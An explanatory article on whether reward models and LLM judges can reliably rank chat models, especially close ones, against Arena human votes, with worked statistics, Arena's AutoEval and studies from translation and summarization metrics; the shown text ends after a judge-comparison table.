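# The Discriminative Power of Reward Models Across Chat Models

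## How reward models score and compare chat models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer to it and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. AI developers build reward models mainly to train chat models, the systems that hold conversations in products such as ChatGPT. Reward models can also be used to compare two chat models without human judges, who are slow and expensive. Both chat models answer the same prompts, a reward model scores all the answers, and the scores are compared. This usually shows when one chat model is far worse than the other. The dispute is over whether it also works for chat models of similar quality, and the leading ones are now very similar.

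### Training on preferences

Reward models are trained on choices between answers. A labeller, usually a person but sometimes another language model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a prompt-chosen-rejected trio. Developers then add a small layer to an existing language model that outputs one number, the answer's score. In the standard design described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), this layer reads the network's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the answer. Training adjusts the whole network until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

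The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, makes "tend to outscore" exact. It gives every competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths. Here the competitors are two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and their strengths are the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂):

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

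Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the trios:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly when the network has scored the rejected answer higher.

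Developers mainly use the finished reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use scores to filter training data. Reward models can also rank finished chat models, though their training loss does not directly optimize for this.

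### What the loss leaves open

The loss contains only a difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, choosing a different constant for each prompt if they like. The difference becomes

[r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant cancels, so the loss doesn't change. A reward model that gives 7 and 6 to two answers fits the data as well as one that gives them −40 and −41. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and call the ambiguity a well-known under-specification of this family of models.

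Chat models therefore have to answer the same prompts for their average scores to be comparable. Each constant c(x) then enters both averages equally and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If model A answers fifty prompts and model B answers fifty others, the gap between their averages may reflect only the constants.

In practice, the per-prompt constants carry some information about answer quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled the answers to 378 prompts from a dataset in which annotators had rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random draw. Removing the prompt-level part of each score, by subtracting the reward model's average for other answers to that prompt, lowered the average rating of the selected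 answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three reward models trained only on pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33. So these models learn something about absolute quality even though the loss doesn't require it. This is useful but not guaranteed, and someone comparing two close chat models has no reason to rely on it, because giving both the same prompts cancels the constants.

Scores from different reward models cannot be compared directly because their scales differ. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ran eight reward models on the same answers and found that some models' scores spanned a range as narrow as −0.1 to 0.4, while others' ranged from about −3,000 to 5,000.

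### Reward models and LLM judges

The reward models described above are scalar, meaning they output only a number. A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge, and it writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. An LLM judge also writes its verdict, but it is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt and no special training. Researchers use these terms differently. Lambert treats generative reward modelling and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing, and Gera and colleagues call everything they test a judge, including scalar reward models.

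Findings about LLM judges may not apply to scalar reward models, or vice versa. An LLM judge's behaviour depends heavily on how the question is asked. Gera and colleagues asked ten language models for judgments in four ways: a mark from 0 to 100, a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", the probability of a "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, and a preference between the answer and a fixed reference answer. The choice of format affected the final rankings nearly as much as the choice of language model. Scalar reward models don't involve a choice of format. Their scores are also continuous and almost never tie, whereas LLM judges reuse a few marks and often produce ties.

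### From answers to chat models

A reward model can judge which of two answers is better (the answer level) or, by combining its scores over many prompts, which of two chat models is better (the model level). Skill at the answer level does not guarantee skill at the model level, where the result depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

A reward model can judge more pairs of answers correctly than another and still rank two chat models wrongly if its errors favor one of them. Suppose that on 100 prompts, model A gives the better answer 55 times and model B 45 times. One reward model misjudges 20% of each model's wins. It counts 44 of A's wins and 9 of B's for A, a total of 53, so A still leads, though by less than it should. A second reward model misjudges only ten pairs, but A gave the better answer in all ten. It counts 45 wins for A and 55 for B, so it ranks B first even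 though it is right on 90% of pairs and the first reward model on only 80%.

There are four usual ways to turn a table of scores into a ranking, and Gera and colleagues tried all of them:

- The mean is a chat model's average score over all prompts.
- The median is its middle score.
- The win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer outscores another chat model's, averaged over all the opponents.
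- Fitted Bradley–Terry strengths treat every comparison of two scores as a contest, and find the strengths that best explain who won.

They can disagree. In this invented example a reward model scores three chat models on five prompts:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
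| Prompt 5 | −9.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | −0.38 | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| **Median** | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Win rate** | 80% | 60% | 10% |

Model A scores highest on four of the five prompts and ranks first by win rate, but a single −9.0 on prompt 5 puts it last by mean. Which ranking is right depends on the reason for that low score. If A told the user to do something dangerous, the mean reflects a serious failure that the win rate counts as an ordinary loss. If the reward model only misread an unusual format, one scoring error outweighs four sound scores in the mean. An outlier has less effect when there are more prompts, but an answer scored ten points too low still shifts a mean over 500 prompts by 0.02, which may be enough to change the order of two close chat models.

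The median agrees with the win rate here, but a ranking by medians can depend on the free constant, which training does not determine. Adding 1 to all three scores on prompt 5 leaves the loss and every win rate unchanged and raises every mean by the same 0.2. But it also raises B's median to 1.5 while A's stays at 1.2, which moves B into first place.

Bradley–Terry strengths keep the order A, B, C. Gera and colleagues likewise note that, without ties, this method ranks models much as the win rate does. However, it smooths individual results. The fitted strengths give A a 67% chance of beating B, although A won four of their five comparisons. This happens because each chat model gets only one strength, and B's rises relative to A's because B won every comparison with C while A lost one.

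### Human votes as the yardstick

Checking whether a reward model ranks chat models correctly requires a reference ranking. The usual one comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. By May 2025 it had gathered over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two chat models to answer it, hiding their names until the visitor votes. The visitor votes by pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad.

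Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, this time with whole chat models as the competitors. The strengths again have no natural zero, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one model's strength to 0 and measures the rest relative to it. The site first used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that most chat models do not change, so the order of their contests should not matter.

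For display, Arena stretches the strengths by a factor of 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the familiar range of chess ratings. Only gaps between ratings mean anything. Under the chess convention, with powers of ten, a gap converts into an expected win rate like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A 400-point lead means that A should win ten times for each loss, or 91% of the time. A 100-point lead means 64%. For small gaps, each point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate. These figures count a tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS does when fitting the ratings. Gera and colleagues leave ties out when they compute win rates between two chat models. With 40 votes for A, 30 for B and 30 ties, A's win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win and 57% if they are left out.

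In December 2023, LMSYS rated GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112, so visitors should have preferred the stronger model in about 65% of votes. The top ratings are now much closer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 on the text leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, which gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51% against Argon. The models in places seven to ten are within 2 points of one another, so the expected win rate between any two of them is at most 50.3%. Even Kimi K3, in twenty-second place with 1488, should win about 44% of votes against the leader. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the votes are noisy and the ratings have margins of error.

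### Measuring agreement

The standard measure at the answer level is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. Random guessing would get 50% on average. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models, around this measure.

At the model level, researchers mostly report Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0. If human votes put the three invented models in the order A, B, C, the ranking by win rate has a tau of 1. The ranking by mean (B, C, A) gets one pair right and two wrong, so its tau is −0.33.

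Tau gives every pair the same weight, so it is a poor guide to how well a reward model orders close pairs. Suppose a reward model ranks twenty chat models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. It orders 180 of the 190 pairs correctly, for a high tau of 0.89, but it gets ten of the nineteen neighbouring pairs wrong, which is slightly worse than chance.

A useful measure of a reward model is its resolution, the smallest real difference in quality between two chat models that it detects reliably and in the right direction. The definition includes direction because a reward model with a consistent bias toward one chat model's style can produce a large, stable gap in the wrong direction, and more prompts will only make that gap look more certain. Resolution can be stated in Arena points. A reward model with a resolution of 100 points could have distinguished GPT-4-Turbo from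 GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, but it could not reliably order any two of the top 22 models of November 2026, which are all within 39 points of each other.

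## The case that reward models rank chat models reliably

Trained reward models disagree with human voters on a third or more of answer pairs, but they may still rank chat models well. A ranking draws on hundreds or thousands of answers, and if the errors hurt every chat model equally, most of them cancel. Studies of 2024 chat models give this view some support, and since July 2026 Arena has relied on it to publish ratings for new chat models before enough people have voted on them.

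### Why errors can cancel

Suppose voters prefer model A's answer to model B's on a share w of prompts, leaving ties out. Suppose also that the reward model matches each vote with probability a, whichever chat model won it. The reward model can then favour A in two ways: by agreeing with a vote for A or by disagreeing with a vote for B. So A's win rate according to the reward model, w′, is

w′ = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

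Subtracting 0.5 from both sides and rearranging gives

w′ − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

If a is above 0.5, the factor 2a − 1 is positive, so w′ falls on the same side of 0.5 as w. The better chat model stays ahead, but by a smaller gap. For example, if a reward model matches 65% of votes and a chat model wins 55% of them, the factor is 0.3, so the 5-point lead becomes 1.5 points and w′ is 0.515. In Arena points, the gap shrinks from 35 to about 10.

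A whole ranking also keeps its order if a is the same for every pair, because each chat model's average win rate over its opponents moves towards 50% by the same factor.

Shrinkage increases the data needed to tell a gap from chance. At the usual 95% level, it takes about 380 votes to show that 55% differs from 50%, and about 4,300 reward model comparisons, or 11 times as many, to show the same for 51.5%. But reward models take little compute to run, so collecting that many comparisons is usually feasible.

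The important assumption is that errors fall evenly on all chat models. To see how much depends on it, let the reward model match votes for A with probability a + d and votes for B with probability a − d. The formula becomes

w′ − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(w − 0.5) + d

The true gap shrinks, but the bias d does not. In the example above, a d of −0.02 is enough to reverse the result. A's win rate comes out at 49.5%, even though the reward model matches similar shares of the votes for A (63%) and for B (67%). Adding prompts doesn't help, because d doesn't average out. Whether reward models rank chat models well therefore depends mostly on how large d is in practice, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

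### Eight reward models and 63 chat models

In December 2024 Gera and colleagues published what they describe as the first large-scale study of how well judges rank chat models. They took answers from 63 chat models to the same 500 prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. They scored every answer in 48 ways, once with each of eight reward models and in four formats with each of ten general language models. This produced about 1.5 million scores.

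For the reference ranking, Gera and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to about 300,000 votes on difficult English prompts, from a file Arena released in August 2024. The ranking covered 59 of the 63 chat models.

The ranking from the best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the human ranking. This means that URM put 91% of pairs of chat models in the same order as the voters did, and ordered about 150 of the 1,711 pairs among the 59 models differently. The best LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reached a tau of 0.83 with nine times as many parameters. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B was the second-best reward model at 0.80, and Eurus-RM-7B was last at 0.64.

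How the scores were combined made little difference for URM, whose tau ranged from 0.81 with medians to 0.82 with means. It mattered somewhat more for ArmoRM, whose tau fell from 0.80 with means to 0.76 with win rates. Means gave a higher tau than win rates for seven of the eight reward models, usually by about 0.01. This is mild evidence that the size of a score difference carries some information beyond its sign.

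These are good results for small models not trained to rank chat models, especially since the votes and the scores concern different prompts. Arena's vote file didn't include the prompts or answers, so Gera and colleagues had to assume that Arena Hard's prompts resembled the voters' prompts. Any mismatch would probably lower tau. On the other hand, the chat models varied a lot in quality, which makes a high tau easier to reach.

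Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which measures pairwise accuracy. The two matched only weakly, and judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking chat models. This could be because the evenness of errors matters as much as their number. But the LLM judges also had slightly different instructions in the two tests, and developers may have tuned newer reward models to do well on RewardBench, either of which could help explain the weak match. A cleaner comparison would measure accuracy and ranking on the same votes.

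### The least accurate reward model ranked best

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 Arena votes on pairs of answers from 20 chat models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues chose strong and popular chat models, expecting these to be harder for reward models to judge, and sampled the votes so that each model would appear about equally often.

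For each reward model, they calculated pairwise accuracy, leaving out ties, and used the model's outputs to rank the 20 chat models. They compared this ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau and Spearman's rank correlation. Spearman's measure is the ordinary correlation between two lists of rank positions, so a chat model ranked ten places off lowers it much more than one ranked one place off.

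The table shows six of their 13 trained reward models and a baseline that prefers the longer answer. The number of misordered pairs follows from tau because 20 chat models make 190 pairs.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation | Misordered pairs (of 190) | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 17 | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 27 | 54.7% |
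| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 41 | 45.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 | 46 | 39.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 22 | 56.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 15 | 54.5% |
| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 0.34 | 67 | 6.1% |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 reward models but ranked the chat models best. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with the votes over 5 percentage points more often but misordered 41 pairs of chat models, compared with 15 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

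The length baseline helps explain how this can happen. Voters tend to like longer answers, so always choosing the longer one gives an accuracy of almost 60%, which is better than Skywork-Gemma's. But the baseline's errors are very uneven across chat models. It favors wordy models over concise ones on nearly every prompt, so it ranks them mostly by length.

InternLM2-7B seems to have a milder form of the same problem. When the shorter answer won the vote, its accuracy dropped to 46%, which is worse than guessing. Skywork-Gemma's accuracy was about the same on those votes as on the rest. It made more errors, but they didn't fall mainly on the chat models that write short answers. Length isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B's accuracy also didn't drop when the shorter answer won (54%), yet its rank correlation was only 0.69.

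However, errors spread evenly across chat models wouldn't be enough to explain why Skywork-Gemma's ranking was so good. At 56.6% accuracy, the factor 2a − 1 is only 0.13, so a chat model that wins 60% of human votes would win 51.3% of the reward model's verdicts, and an average one would win 50%. Each chat model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons. Over that many, chance alone often moves a win rate by a point or more, so many neighbours in the ranking should have changed places.

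The likely explanation is that when Skywork-Gemma disagreed with voters, it tended to side with the stronger chat model. A reward model that always preferred the stronger chat model's answer would rank the chat models perfectly, but if stronger chat models won 58% of the votes on average, its accuracy would be only 58%. Many votes for a weaker chat model reflect one visitor's taste or a hasty reading, and a reward model that has learned what people like on average will be counted as wrong on those votes. Gera and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because all eight of their reward models gave win rates more extreme than the human ones, whereas the simple formula predicts less extreme ones.

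Some of the disagreement is noise in the votes, so low pairwise accuracy is weaker evidence against a reward model than it first appears. The simple formula can underestimate how much of a gap remains.

An inaccurate reward model can also rank chat models well, but it needs more prompts to do so. Skywork-Gemma's accuracy was similar in every large language group, between 54.6% and 59.2%, but its rank correlation fell from 0.83 on 1,779 Russian prompts to 0.60 on 568 German prompts and 0.57 on 338 Korean prompts. Chinese had about as many prompts as Russian (1,823) but a higher correlation, 0.96. The human ranking is also noisier in smaller groups, so the reward model doesn't account for all of the decline. Athene-RM-70B, which was about ten points more accurate, declined much less and still had a correlation of 0.84 on both the German and the Korean prompts.

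The PPE evidence has limits. Six of PPE's nine authors also wrote the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark isn't an independent check on Arena's votes. All the chat models date from 2024 or earlier. Frick and colleagues don't recommend choosing reward models by rank correlation, because pairwise accuracy better predicted the results of their training experiment.

### Arena's AutoEval

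Arena now makes the most ambitious use of reward models for ranking. It normally lists a new chat model only once the model's rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which supplies a provisional rating in the meantime. Arena says this takes less than an hour, while collecting votes takes days. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" on the leaderboard and updates them when enough people have voted.

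The text ratings come from a scalar reward model that Arena trained on millions of comparisons from its own site. Arena says this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but doesn't report the accuracy itself. It also says the LLM judges struggle when two strong answers have different merits, while the reward model still identifies the one voters prefer.

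To rate a new chat model, AutoEval goes through four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from the live site.
2. It keeps one answer to each prompt and has the new chat model write the other.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a fractional vote.
4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on other chat models and calculates ratings by its usual method.

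The formula in step 3 is a softmax, which for two answers is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula used in training. If the new chat model's answer scores 0.2 higher, that model gets 0.55 of a vote and its opponent gets 0.45. Counting only which answer scored higher would ignore the size of the gap. A chat model that led by 0.2 on every prompt would then win 100% of the comparisons, even though the scores imply that people would prefer its answers about 55% of the time.

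Fractional votes can also avoid the shrinkage in the simple formula if the reward model is calibrated. This means that when it gives answers 0.55 of a vote, people prefer those answers 55% of the time. The average fractional vote then equals the human win rate, even if the reward model is often unsure about single pairs. Calibration is especially important because AutoEval mixes its votes with human ones. If the fractional votes were too close to 0.5, an excellent new chat model would be rated too low compared with rivals that people had judged. Arena says that it models ties and calibration explicitly in training, but it doesn't report how well calibrated the finished reward model is.

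But a reward model can be calibrated on average and still overrate one particular chat model. This is the bias d again, and even a small bias matters, because an average vote that is 1 percentage point too high raises a chat model's rating by about 7 points.

Arena tested AutoEval on chat models that the reward model could not have seen. It trained a version of the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, rated all the chat models released after that date, and compared the ratings with those from live votes. The rank correlation was above 0.98, and Arena says most AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the live scores.

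It also checked how often AutoEval picked the better of two chat models, across more than 40 models. Accuracy was above 90% when the live ratings differed by more than 10 points and 100% when they differed by more than 15. Arena describes chat models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable even with live votes.

If these figures hold up, they are the best evidence that reward models can separate close chat models. A 15-point gap means the better chat model wins just 52% of votes. A reward model that can detect a gap of that size could tell the leader of the November 2026 leaderboard from Kimi K3, 39 points behind, but not from the runner-up, 7 points behind. The result would also mean that bias seldom differed by more than about 2 percentage points between the chat models tested.

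However, the 90% figure is ambiguous. It may cover only pairs between 10 and 15 points apart, or all pairs more than 10 points apart. The second reading would make the claim much weaker, because pairs with wide gaps would make up most of the total. If 700 pairs were more than 10 points apart, and 50 of these were less than 15 points apart, AutoEval could get all 50 wrong and still be 93% accurate. The 15-point figure doesn't have this problem, because AutoEval made no errors on pairs that far apart.

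Arena doesn't give an average error in rating points, which would be more useful than a correlation. Many small swaps among neighbours can occur even with a rank correlation of 0.98. The new chat models' ratings could also all be 20 points too high, which would keep those models in the right order but misplace them among the older ones. The statement about confidence intervals makes a large error of this sort unlikely, but it covers only "most" scores.

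The test conditions also favored Arena's reward model. It was trained on votes from the site's users and then predicted votes on the same site, on the same sort of prompts, for chat models released within about three months of its training data. Reward models that developers download and use on their own prompts don't have these advantages. Even Arena expects to keep retraining its reward model, since voters' tastes change and the differences between chat models become subtler. It suggests a fairly modest use for the reward model, which is to shortlist promising chat models before a full live evaluation.

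### Outside checks

Arena has a commercial interest in the success of AutoEval. It began as a research project at Berkeley but has sold evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), which puts its annualised revenue at $100 million in June. Arena could readily sell these customers ratings that arrive within an hour. This commercial interest doesn't show that the reported results are wrong, but Arena supplied the reward model, the votes and the test, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test.

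The live ratings used to check the reward model's rankings also have critics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for private testing before release, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to its data. Arena disputed several of the figures and replied that pre-release testing raises scores only minimally. The dispute concerns Arena's human ratings and predates AutoEval. But a reward model trained on Arena's votes would tend to reproduce any distortion in them, and a high correlation with the live ratings would not reveal it.

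The nearest outside evidence on newer chat models concerns LLM judges, and it is less encouraging. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked chat models by having an LLM judge compare each one with a fixed opponent, called an anchor. For a dozen anchors, including GPT-4.1 and o3 Mini, tau with Arena's ranking was between 0.43 and 0.54, so the judge ordered 71% to 77% of pairs as the voters did. These rankings agreed closely (0.91 to 0.96) with the one the judge produced when it compared every chat model with every other, which suggests that the gap came mainly from the judge's disagreement with the voters rather than from the use of a single anchor. A reward model trained on Arena votes should do better because it learned from those voters. Still, given this result, the taus of 0.8 from 2024 may not carry over to current chat models.

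Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, worked on the same problem as AutoEval: placing a new chat model on the human scale before anyone has voted on it. They also used LLM judges, but their equation applies just as naturally to a reward model. If θ_A and θ_B are two chat models' strengths according to human voters, then

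P(judge prefers A) = σ(c(θ_A − θ_B) + h)

Here c is the judge's sensitivity to differences that people care about, and h is its bias, which depends on features of the answers such as length and formatting. As in the averaging formula with d, the true gap is scaled and a bias is added. Zhou and colleagues estimate c and h from older chat models that have both human and automatic votes, then use them to correct the new chat model's result. On Arena data, their method placed chat models more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

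They also prove that extra automatic votes can reduce the error in a new chat model's rating only so far, because the margins of error in the older chat models' human ratings carry over to it. Their correction also assumes that the judge treats the new chat model's answers as it treated older answers with the same features. If the new chat model has some other quality that the judge favors and people don't, the method counts that quality as strength.

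## The case that reward models fail when chat models are close

A reward model can rank a large group of chat models well and still be no help in choosing between the best two. In most studies, most pairs of chat models differ widely in quality, and critics argue that reward models' high correlations come from these easy pairs. If so, a high correlation is weak evidence that a reward model can make the comparisons that matter most to developers, such as whether a new version of a chat model is better than the last one.

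### How easy pairs raise the correlation

Suppose a study covers ten chat models. Five leading ones are almost equal in quality, and the other five are weaker and well separated. Ten chat models make 45 pairs, of which 10 are close (those among the leaders) and 35 are wide. A reward model orders all the wide pairs correctly, but it can't tell the leaders apart and gets only 5 of the 10 close pairs right, as guessing would on average. In total it orders 40 pairs correctly and 5 wrongly:

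tau = (40 − 5) / 45 = 0.78

This is nearly as high as the 0.82 that the best reward model reached in Gera and colleagues' study. But among the top five chat models, the reward model's tau is 0.

The choice of chat models can raise tau without any change in the reward model. If the study adds five more chat models, all weak and well separated, there are 105 pairs but still only 10 close ones, and tau rises to (100 − 5) / 105 = 0.90. Tau also depends on luck. A random order of the five leaders could get anywhere from none to all of the close pairs right, so tau in the original study could fall anywhere between 0.56 and 1. Two reward models with no ability to rank the leaders could easily score 0.69 and 0.87, and the second would look much better.

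A small bias in a real reward model has much the same effect as random guessing would. For the earlier example of a reward model that matches 65% of votes, a bias of 1 percentage point cancels a human lead of 3.3 percentage points, or about 23 Arena points. This reward model would correctly order all pairs with a larger lead, but it would reverse any closer pair in which the bias favored the weaker chat model. Many pairs among the leading chat models of November 2026 are closer than that.

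### Evidence from translation and summarization

Researchers in machine translation had this problem before ChatGPT existed. They use automatic metrics to compare translation systems, usually scoring a translation by its similarity to a human one. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that the two translations share. Each year, the organisers of a competition called the Conference on Machine Translation check the metrics against human ratings. In 2019 they found correlations as high as 0.9 across all the competing systems. But in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it was near zero or negative for the top four.

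Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed these data using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and is very sensitive to outliers. They recalculated the correlations after removing systems whose human ratings were far from the median. For English–German, removing two outliers from the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so almost all of it had come from giving low scores to obviously bad systems.

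Metrics can also misjudge systems that differ widely in quality. Most metrics overrated a poor Gujarati–English system, and excluding it raised BLEU's correlation for that language pair from 0.83 to 0.97.

Mathur and colleagues were cautious about the low correlations among the top systems, because a correlation over four systems is very unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. They found similar swings in small groups of similar systems at every level of quality. This suggests that metrics are less reliable when systems are close in quality, not specifically when quality is high, and that some of the apparent failure is noise. They also compared systems in pairs and found that BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points, the size most published papers reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about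 half the time.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured agreement on close pairs directly. To find a realistic gap, they surveyed recent summarization papers. The two best systems in a paper differed by an average of 0.49 points on ROUGE-1, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. They then calculated tau using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores, which for ROUGE-1 meant a gap of at most 0.5 points. For BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, the table shows the closest 20% of pairs. SummEval and REALSumm are collections of human ratings covering 16 and 25 systems respectively.

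| Metric and dataset | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

On close pairs, ROUGE-1 performed at or barely above chance. Its respectable overall correlations came from pairs 5 to 10 points apart.

The exact figures are uncertain because SummEval had only about 24 close pairs and human ratings for just 100 summaries per system. Two human rankings from different samples of that size would agree with a tau of only 0.80 to 0.85, and most of the disagreements would probably be over close pairs. So Deutsch and colleagues may have counted ROUGE-1 as wrong in some cases where the human ranking was wrong.

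They also chose the close pairs by metric score rather than human rating, so their result applies to a researcher who sees a small lead in the scores and wants to know whether to believe it. Resolution concerns the reverse situation, where one system is slightly better and the metric may or may not detect it. ROUGE and BLEU are also much cruder than a reward model. These studies show how much a wide range of quality can inflate a correlation, but they don't measure the effect for reward models.

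### The same test on chat models

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, adapted the method to chat models and improved it in two ways. They chose close pairs by Arena rating and kept only those whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap, which excludes most pairs for which the human order might be wrong. They tested 12 LLM judges, but no trained reward models, on 18 chat models.

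As the permitted gap between chat models narrowed, agreement with Arena fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, tau dropped by 0.25 when the chat models were within about 40 Arena points of each other. At a 40-point gap, the better chat model should win 56% of the time.

This is a large drop, but not to the level of guessing. When GPT-4o compared answers in pairs, its tau over all the chat models was about 0.75. After a drop of 0.25, it would still order three-quarters of the close pairs correctly. The estimate is rough, because 18 chat models make only 153 pairs, and few are both close in rating and clearly separated by votes.

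### Five judges and nine chat models

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a ranking depends on the judge. It used 4,000 Arena votes from 2025 on answers from nine chat models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The votes covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs of models. Five LLM judges, none of them a trained reward model, compared the same answers the voters had seen. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and if it picked different winners, the result counted as a tie.

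Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the judges' median tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8. The actual median was 0.67. Agreement on single answers was low for every judge, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.05 to 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

On 23 of the 33 pairs, the votes showed a statistically significant winner. The last three columns of the table show each judge's results on these clear pairs under the same significance test.

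| LLM judge | Tau | Misordered pairs (of 36) | Agreed with voters | Contradicted voters | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

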